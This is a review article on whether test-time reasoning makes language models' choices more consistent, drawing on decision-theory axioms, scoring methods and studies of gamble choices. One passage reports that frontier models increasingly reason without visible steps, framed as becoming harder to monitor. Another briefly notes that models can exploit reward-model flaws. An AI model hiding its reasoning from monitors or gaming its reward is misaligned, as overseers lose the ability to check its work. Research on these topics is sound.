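# Test-time reasoning and the consistency of choices in reasoning-trained language models

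## Reasoning models and what consistent choice requires

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. A chat model, tuned to follow instructions and converse, starts its answer immediately. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

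Language models now help people make decisions about hiring, medical care and money, as Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparks of Rationality*. A model's recommendations can each look sensible and still be inconsistent with one another. For example, a model might favour one treatment when given survival rates and another when given the equivalent death rates, or it might prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists have long studied such failures in people. The way reasoning models learn gives some reason to expect that longer reasoning will remove these failures and some reason to expect that it will produce new ones, so the question has to be tested empirically.

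### The thinking phase and how training lengthens it

The text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer is called its thinking, and researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, a chat model, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o tried one approach in a few steps and did not check the result, while R1 tried several approaches and repeatedly verified them. R1's thinking followed a regular pattern across many problems. It stated the goal, broke the problem down to reach a provisional solution, then re-examined that solution, often several times, before answering.

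Before reasoning models, users could get a chat model to write out some intermediate steps by telling it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's attempts at a problem, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI kept its training method private, but DeepSeek published much of its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

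For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts at each question. A fixed rule then compared each final answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the thinking and the answer in the required format. The algorithm next worked out how far each attempt stood above or below its group:

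advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts, including the thinking, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

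This reward does not depend on the length of the reasoning, but R1-Zero's reasoning still grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Over the same period, its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections. The most likely explanation is that the model reached the right answer more often when it caught its own mistakes, so training reinforced this habit and the extra text that came with it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, and that its accuracy improved with more time spent thinking.

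All of this depends on having an answer to check. A rule cannot grade a preference for a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, or for a quiet flat over a central one. For general requests, DeepSeek instead used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which responses a judge would rate higher. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, not the thinking. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps with them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's flaws. So, at least for R1, no stage of the published training directly rewarded consistent preferences, and any consistency in its choices would be a by-product of something else.

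Early signs suggested that habits learned on mathematics do not carry over to every task. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) recounts a similar finding that chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and little or not at all on most others.

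Experimenters can vary thinking in several ways. They can compare a reasoning model with a chat model, but the two also differ in training. They can switch thinking on or off in a hybrid model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Or they can leave thinking on and ask for more or less of it through a setting known as thinking effort. Results from one design do not necessarily hold for another. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 with thinking switched off did worse on numerical questions than chat models of the previous generation, and suggested that adding the ability to think may have damaged the non-thinking mode. If so, a gap between the two modes partly reflects that damage. Thinking effort can also be hard to control. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 struggled to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt, so the amount of thinking a user asks for can differ widely from the amount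 the model produces.

### The conditions of consistent choice

The tests for consistent choice come from decision theory, where a preference is usually a judgement that one option is more desirable than another. In experiments on language models, researchers observe only what a model picks, or what it writes when asked to compare options. A model's "preference" here therefore means a pattern in its answers and implies nothing about an inner life.

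| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or holds them equal | Between tea and coffee, an agent may favour either or be indifferent, but may not declare them incomparable |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Tea over coffee and coffee over water means tea over water |
| Independence axiom | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged | Someone who prefers Rome to Oslo also prefers a 30% chance of Rome to a 30% chance of Oslo, with no trip otherwise |
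| Frame invariance | The agent chooses the same way when different words describe the same outcomes | "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" lead to the same choice of treatment |
| Order invariance | The agent chooses the same option wherever it stands in the list | Swapping two CVs does not change who gets the interview |

Completeness differs from the other requirements because a test's design can guarantee it. If the experimenter requires an answer and counts it as the preference, then every pair of options has a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point about theories that equate preference with choice. A test can find a failure of completeness only if it allows answers like "I cannot compare these".

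The independence axiom says that if an agent likes B at least as much as A, then for any C and any probability p, it must like {pB, (1−p)C} at least as much as {pA, (1−p)C}. Here {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The rationale is that C has the same probability in both lotteries, so it should not affect the comparison. Many people violate the axiom and see nothing wrong with doing so. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s that many people prefer a sure prize to a larger, slightly risky one, but switch to the larger one when both prizes are unlikely.

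Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked the assumptions behind the standard theory by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already rejected the idea behind independence, which Tversky and Kahneman call cancellation, and transitivity was open to question. Everyone had accepted invariance, the rule that merely redescribing the options must not change the choice, and theorists usually assumed it without stating it. Yet people violate it. Among respondents who read statistics for two lung cancer treatments as survival rates, 18% favoured radiation over surgery, compared with 44% of those who read the same statistics as death rates. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

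Language models have a well-known tendency to let the order of options affect their choices. DeepSeek encountered this while building R1, when it used its own chat model to judge pairs of responses. To offset the bias, it had the model judge each pair four times, with the two responses randomly labelled A or B, and averaged the verdicts.

A standard defence of a model that fails a test of this sort is that it may have the ability being tested but have been thrown off by the phrasing of the question. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, using psychology's distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. The defence is fair for an arithmetic test but helps much less with frame and order invariance, because those tests are meant to detect sensitivity to phrasing and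 layout.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The money pump is the classic argument that inconsistency has a cost. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates it with a dean and a candidate in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each offers a bit more prestige for slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then holds the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Each trade agreed with the candidate's preferences, so the fault must lie in the combination of those preferences.

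This version fails if the candidate knows the whole sequence in advance. The candidate can then see that accepting the second trade will lead to accepting the third and ending up with A minus the payments. C is better than that, so the candidate stops at C. Gustafsson fixes this by putting the payment first. The candidate holds A and may pay now to keep it for good. A candidate who declines will be offered a swap of A for B and, after declining that too, a swap of A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last step, where it would take C over A. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first step is then a choice between paying a little to keep A and ending up with B, so the candidate pays, even though declining all three offers would have left it with A for free.

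A reasoning model that plans ahead may refuse the dean's second trade and still have circular preferences, so avoiding the simple money pump is little evidence that its preferences are consistent. Asking the model for all three comparisons is safer because it tests for the cycle directly.

### Consistent, correct, human, profitable

Four different virtues tend to get mixed up in this area, and a model can have one without the others.

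Consistency does not make a choice good. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, imagine someone who judges apartments solely by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. This is a terrible way to choose a home, but a person who counts correctly will judge the same apartment the same way every time.

Consistency also does not require an agent to maximize expected value, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility scale. (Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some mixture of the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one.) The scale can differ between agents and need not be proportional to money.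 For example, suppose a cautious agent's utility for a sum of money is its square root. A sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent takes the $40 even though the gamble's expected value is $10 higher. Its preferences still satisfy all four conditions, and it makes the same choice under any wording, in any order, and when the chances of both prizes are halved.

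Tversky and Kahneman noted that if people ranked gambles by their expected money value, framing would never affect their choices, because the arithmetic gives the same result under every description. A model that calculates expected value will therefore pass many tests of consistency on gambles. But passing them is little evidence of how it would choose between job candidates or flats, which don't come with probabilities and payoffs to multiply.

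*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) measured human likeness separately from payoff maximization, comparing 20 language models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The people's choices correlated only weakly with the agent's (0.14), apparently in part because the experimenters had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff. Yet switching between gains and losses changed the people's choices considerably less than the chat models'. On this small set of gambles, then, people maximized poorly but chose fairly consistently. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human subjects should look at different results from one who wants a coherent adviser.

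### Two opposed expectations

Deliberation might be expected to correct quick errors, and Tversky and Kahneman's work on people offers an argument for this. They asked respondents to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000; the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of respondents. Combined, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whether the respondent wins or loses. When the experimenters presented the combined options, every respondent chose the better one. People rarely convert a problem into a standard form unprompted, but a reasoning model has thousands of tokens in which to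 do so.

Evidence from older chat models supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models thousands of choices between gambles. The models chose noisily when asked for an immediate answer, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When asked to reason step by step, they came close to maximizing expected value. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

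Deliberation could also make choices less consistent, by adding considerations and excuses. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had students rate the same objects twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, and told some of them to think hard about their reasons. On a 50-point scale, ratings of Chinese ideograms shifted by an average of 7.85 points among students who deliberated and 5.83 among those who went by first impressions. Paintings and jellybeans showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that deliberation draws attention to whichever features are easy to put into words, and not to the same ones each time. The effects were modest, the samples were small, and students deliberated over each ideogram for less than five seconds, so these results are weak evidence about a language model that can reason for thousands of tokens.

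Still, reasoning models show some behaviour that would fit. R1 tends to go back over formulations of a problem that it has already considered, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination, and its accuracy in mathematics falls once its thinking passes a certain length, which varies by problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall from several other studies. However, *OptimalThinkingBench* found little sign that overthinking significantly harmed Qwen3's accuracy. Accuracy is also only a proxy for consistency, since a model could be wrong more often but in the same way every time.

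Excuses are easier to spot in a model's reasoning. Tak and colleagues illustrate them with a model that is prompted to be afraid and offered either $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. In its reasoning, the model writes that the gamble has the higher expected value, then rejects it because the user wants to see fear. In their experiments, thinking made models more consistent under neutral conditions but also more responsive to emotional prompts, so the extra text can either help a model calculate or give it a pretext for its choice.

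Both expectations could be right, but about different choices. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis predicted that deliberation would do no harm when the information was simple enough to take in at once, and in their last two experiments the harm did depend on how complex the information was. A gamble with two payoffs and stated probabilities is simple in this sense, and a model can use arithmetic to converge on an answer. No similar calculation settles a choice between two flats that differ in rent, light, noise and distance from work, and each new run of reasoning can weigh these factors differently.

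## How consistency is scored when a model's answers vary

One answer per question reveals little about what a model prefers if each run of reasoning can weigh the same factors differently. A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between a gamble and a sure payment, then swaps their order and asks again. If the answers disagree, the model may favour whichever option comes first, or it may be undecided. A model that picks the gamble 60% of the time in either order has no order bias, but its two answers will still disagree in 48% of such tests.

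### From repeated answers to scores

Repeating each question separates the two explanations. Ge and colleagues put every question to each model 10 times in identical words. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so that the answers would show its natural spread. They repeated this with the options swapped, with losses in place of gains, and with different requests for an explanation. They excluded outputs without a valid choice. The choice rate p(x) is the share of valid answers to version x of a question that pick one particular option, such as the gamble.

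Decisiveness measures how close a model comes to giving the same answer every time:

decisiveness = average over all versions of max{p(x), 1 − p(x)}

It runs from 0.5, for a model that splits evenly, to 1. Order consistency measures how far the choice rate moves when the options swap places:

order consistency = 1 − average over all questions of |p(gamble listed first) − p(gamble listed second)|

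If a model picks the gamble 90% of the time when the gamble comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, its more common answer is the gamble in the first order (0.9) and the sure payment in the second (0.7). Its decisiveness is therefore (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, and its order consistency is 1 − |0.9 − 0.3| = 0.4. The table compares this model with three simpler ones.

| Imaginary model | Picks the gamble when it is first | Picks the gamble when it is second | Decisiveness | Order consistency |
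|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the gamble | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Leans towards the first option | 90% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Decisiveness and order consistency are each of little use alone. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly decisive, even though the content of the options has no effect on its choice. Random choice gives perfect order consistency because the model picks each option equally often in either order.

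The table assumes that the researcher knows the exact rates. With only 10 answers per version, a model that answers by coin toss will rarely split five to five in both orders, and the formula counts the accidental difference as an order effect. The coin-tossing model's expected order consistency is about 0.82 instead of 1, while a model that never changes its answer is unaffected. Some of the gap between a decisive reasoning model and a hesitant chat model can therefore be sampling noise. With 50 answers per version, the coin-tossing model's expected score rises to about 0.92. Ge and colleagues tried 50 and found little qualitative change, so noise probably does not explain the large gaps in their data, but it could easily explain a small gap between two models.

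For the human scores in the same study, p(x) is the share of participants who chose an option, so a low decisiveness can reflect disagreement between people even if each person is consistent. If 60% of participants would always take the gamble and 40% never would, the group's decisiveness is 0.6.

With thinking off, researchers can avoid sampling noise. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, told five models to answer with only a "1" or a "2" and read the probability of each directly from the model's output. This method doesn't work for a reasoning model, because the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning before it, which differs from run to run. The model's true choice rate is an average over all the reasoning it might produce, and researchers can estimate it only by running the model in full many times.

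The third score needs more care than its name suggests:

frame consistency = 1 − average over all questions of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

In one pair from Ge and colleagues, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. An agent that maximizes expected value takes the gamble in the gain version, because the expected gain of 4,000 is more than 3,500, and avoids it in the loss version, because the expected loss of 4,000 is also more than 3,500. So p(gain) is 1, p(loss) is 0, and the score is 1.

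But winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, whereas the survival and death rates for a lung cancer treatment describe the same outcome. An agent could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still score 0 on this pair, if it is cautious enough to take the sure option both times. This score therefore rewards maximizing expected value, and a low result does not prove a failure of frame invariance. When two wordings do describe the same outcomes, the appropriate score is one minus the difference between the two choice rates.

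### Transitivity when choices vary

Transitivity is a rule about fixed preferences, so researchers have to restate it before they can test it on choices that vary, and they have to avoid mistaking noise for a cycle in preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that any claim that an individual violates transitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that such evidence was still lacking for people.

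Weak stochastic transitivity applies the transitivity rule to the model's majority choices. P(A,B) is the probability that the model chooses A over B. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then P(A,C) must also be at least ½.

The mixture model of transitive preferences instead treats each answer as a draw from a collection of rankings. Every ranking in the collection is transitive, but the agent may use a different one each time. This puts a limit on the choice rates. Take any single ranking and give it one point if A is above B, another point if B is above C, and minus one if A is above C. The total can never exceed 1, because a ranking that earns both points must also lose one. An average over many rankings obeys the same limit:

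P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, the choice rates fit the mixture model exactly when this holds for every three options in every order.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. A reasoning model comparing three flats might settle on the ranking A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in two thirds of runs each. These majority choices go in a circle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, but the mixture model holds because each run follows a sensible ranking. Wasson and colleagues give the reverse example of a model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. It passes the majority test and fails the mixture model, since 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, above the limit of 1.

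*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now mainly of historical interest. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions. The gambles came from experiments on people. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. People can fall into cycles with such sets because they tend to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, whose chances are similar, but the better chance between the two ends, where the difference is hard to ignore.

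The models answered 60,000 questions, each with a single token, so none could reason first. For every model, gamble set and number format, Song and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each transitivity condition fitted the answers than a statistical model without one. Of 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, 10 of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. More than half arose when the questions showed chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

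Song and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning behind the chat and instruct versions caused the violations. The base models' lack of violations may be weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. A model that chooses at random for every pair easily satisfies the mixture model, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Song and colleagues also pooled the two orders of each pair before testing, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would have a choice rate of 50% for every pair and would satisfy both conditions without having any preference among the gambles.

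Wasson and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the Llama study, later showed how much inconsistency pooling can hide. They asked GPT-5.2 and four other models, all with thinking off, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Each pair was presented in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity and order. Of these, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 13 satisfied the mixture model. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and ranked the principles in almost the same order. Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied the mixture model on average but in none of its separate sets. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

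Averaging across orders and wordings makes the mixture model easier to satisfy. Combining two collections of transitive rankings gives a larger collection of transitive rankings, so an average of sets that pass must also pass. An average of sets that fail may pass too. A researcher should therefore test transitivity separately for each order and wording before combining them.

### A steady choice can hide sensitivity

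Even separate choice rates can miss an effect if they are already close to 0% or 100%. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, makes this visible because it returns a choice and a probability for each option, and writes no text. In October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026) gave Jev a classic framing problem. One option was certain, the other was risky with the same expected value, and the wording presented the same consequences as either gains or losses.

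Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses with the gain wording and in 485 with the loss wording. In the original experiment on people, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%. Framing barely affected Jev's choices, which gives a consistency of 0.97. But the loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points. Jev's confidence figures imply that the probability of the certain option fell from roughly 95% to roughly 60%. The certain option was still more probable, and Jev always chooses the more probable option. Consistency calculated from the probabilities would be about 0.66.

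In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, and this time the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points. The direction of the wording's effect therefore depends on the scenario, and Jev does not have a simple human-like bias towards risk when the wording mentions losses. Two scenarios are too few to tell which direction is more common.

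Such hidden shifts matter when software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues imagine a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. If the probability shifts from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person, even though the model's preferred answer stays the same.

A chat model with a 60/40 preference for a sure payment over a gamble, sampled at a temperature of 1, would pick the gamble in about 40% of runs, so repeated runs would show whether rewording the question shifts that preference. Repeated runs could miss the shift in a reasoning model, because its thinking may reliably tip a close decision the same way, which would put its choice rate near 0% or 100% whether the preference is strong or slight. Experimenters can test for the shift by varying the sure payment until the model switches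 to the gamble, then comparing the switching points under the two wordings. They can also use the same series of payments to check for monotonicity, meaning that improving an option never lowers the rate at which the model picks it.

Repetition is also limited because it measures variation on only one question. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version of the problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one. Someone who repeated only one version would have seen perfect decisiveness and drawn the wrong conclusion about how Jev handles the rule. Ten answers to each of 50 different questions are usually more informative than 500 answers to one.

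### Three ways to compare more thinking with less

To learn whether thinking makes a model more consistent, researchers need to compare scores, and the available comparisons change different things.

Sibling models start from the same base model and then receive different training, one to converse and the other to reason. Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were generally more consistent, included sibling pairs such as the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B. Siblings have the same size and learned from the same initial text, which may not be true of models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. But the reasoning sibling has had different training and also thinks before it answers, and either could explain a better score. The chat sibling may also have learned from examples of reasoning, as Olmo 3 7B Instruct did because its training continued from an early version of Olmo 3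 7B Think. Comparing siblings is most useful for deciding which of the two to use.

Switching thinking on and off in a hybrid model holds training fixed because both modes use the same learned weights, so any difference in scores must come from the switch. But a model may still reason in its answer with thinking off, which makes the switch's effect less clear. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. Reinforcement learning can make the two modes even less distinct. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the off mode's improvement from this training to thinking behaviour that leaks in from the on mode.

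Researchers can stop this visible leakage by allowing only a one-token answer, but a model can still work something out internally before it produces that token, and models are getting much better at this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves unwritten reasoning, so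 the trend will probably continue.

Comparing the expected values of two simple gambles is a short calculation that a recent model can plausibly do with thinking off. If the model's choices are equally consistent with thinking on and off, it may have done the same calculation both times. The on/off comparison tests the effect of written thinking, and it becomes a weaker test of reasoning in general as models improve.

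Researchers can also leave thinking on and vary the effort level. With several levels, they can see whether consistency keeps rising, levels off or starts to fall as thinking gets longer, which they couldn't learn by only turning thinking on and off. They need to record how many tokens the model actually produced, since this can differ from what they requested. Sorting a model's answers by length instead of varying the setting can be misleading, because a close decision may both prompt longer thinking and split the answers. Long thinking and inconsistency would then appear together even if neither caused the other. Asking the same questions at every effort level avoids this problem, as long as the setting changes how much the model thinks.

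## Choices between gambles in reasoning and chat models

If thinking makes choices more consistent, the effect should be clearest for gambles with stated odds, because a model can choose between them using arithmetic. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models on such gambles and found a large difference in consistency. The cause of that difference is much harder to determine from their data.

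### Three pairs of options

Their 20 models included three reasoning models and four chat models from leading companies, seven smaller open models, and six snapshots from partway through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also paid 360 people in the United States to answer six questions each. Every question came from one of three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
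|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximizes expected value chooses A, A and B. The most obvious rules of thumb are to always choose the bigger prize, which gives a different answer on the third pair, or to always choose the better chance of winning, which gives different answers on the first two. The pairs resemble well-known examples from the psychology of risk, with the numbers changed so that models were less likely to have memorized the answers.

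Besides swapping the two options, the researchers varied the presentation in three ways. They put the word "Lose" in front of the same amounts, which reverses all the maximizer's answers. They asked for only the letter of the chosen option, the letter with a one-sentence explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. In most questions, they also replaced the odds with histories, which are lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from each option. People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. In the classic experiments on this effect, people try the options themselves, whereas here the models only read a record.

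Each model was asked 36 questions with stated odds and 288 with histories, so any score that pools all the questions depends mostly on the ones with histories.

### Two clusters of models

Ge and colleagues correlated the choice rates of pairs of models across the questions. The frontier models formed two clusters, one with the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within each cluster and typically about 0.6 or lower between them.

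The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the expected-value maximizer, while the chat models' correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. The closest match was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's. The open models divided in the same way, and when the odds were stated, the four open reasoning models had correlations of at least 0.98 with one another. The split remained when eight models were tested with small changes to the opening words of the prompt. The average correlation in that test was 0.91 between two reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a chat model.

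Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the frontier reasoning models but strongly affected the chat models. The two groups differed less in decisiveness, since even the chat models usually gave the same answer when the researchers repeated an identical question. The chat models' inconsistency came more from how the question was laid out than from random variation.

Histories made the task harder, since to match the maximizer a model presumably had to work out which of two lists had the higher average. All the frontier models maximized payoffs less and chose more like people when they read histories instead of odds. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the chat models. Nearly all the shifts among open reasoning models were also large, though models with 30 or 32 billion parameters shifted less than those with 7 billion.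 Only the strongest reasoning models chose in much the same way under both formats. In slides about the study, Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only stated odds may overstate how rational models are.

The length of the lists does not seem to explain the shift, since many models came closer to the maximizer with 100 payoffs than with 20. People shifted in the opposite direction from the models, making choices closer to payoff maximization when they read histories.

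### What the fitted parameters measure

A correlation with a maximizer does not reveal why a model falls short. It might dislike risk, misjudge probabilities or choose erratically. To separate these possibilities, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. For options with a single prize, the calculation runs as follows:

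value of winning x = x^σ, and value of losing x = −(x^σ)

weight of probability p: w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

utility of a chance p of x = w(p) × value of x

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The parameter σ describes the attitude to risk. Below 1, each extra unit of winnings adds less value, which makes an agent cautious about gains. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. With both at 1, utility equals expected value. The last parameter, β, describes how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher utility. If two options differ in utility by 0.005, an agent with a β of 1,000 picks the better one 99% of the time. With a β of 200 it does so 73% of the time, and with a β of 0.01 it is tossing a coin. The researchers estimated β separately for gains and losses and capped it at 1,000. With stated odds,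 they obtained these values:

| Chooser | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
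| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

The values in the σ column overlap for reasoning models, chat models and people, but in the β columns every reasoning model is above every chat model. The gap in β is narrower with histories, where the values are at least 100 for the reasoning models and at most 39 for the chat models. On this evidence, the two kinds of model differ mainly in decisiveness and not in their attitude to risk.

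The evidence for a difference in β is much better than the evidence for a shared attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues estimate σ at 0.87 for GPT-5.1 but report a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate. The reason is that agents with different attitudes to risk can make the same choices in all three pairs. A cautious agent with a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 chooses A, A and B, as do a risk-seeking agent with a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16 and an agent that maximizes expected value. In the second pair, with the larger prize scaled to 1, the cautious agent values the gamble at 0.737 and the sure payment at 0.733, while the risk-seeking agent values them at 0.824 and 0.622. A decisive model chooses the gamble in both cases, so we cannot tell these agents apart from three pairs of choices. For people, the interval for σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which covers almost any attitude to risk.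 Ge and colleagues advise treating the parameters as rough qualitative comparisons.

Choices between options with equal expected values can reveal an attitude to risk that is not visible in other choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models took a gamble over a surer alternative. GPT-5-nano took the gamble in 99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value, 0.2% when it had the lower, and only 14% when the two were equal. GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern, at 99%, 3% and 28%. Both models look risk-neutral when the expected values differ, but tend to choose the surer option when they are equal.

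A low β can also reflect order bias as well as randomness. The formulas don't account for the order of the options, so if the researchers pooled the two orders, a chat model that always picks the first option would get the same low β as one that answers at random. They probably did pool them, since their error estimates assume about 20 answers per condition and they collected ten in each order. The chat models were fairly consistent on identical questions but very sensitive to order, so some of their apparent indecision is probably order bias.

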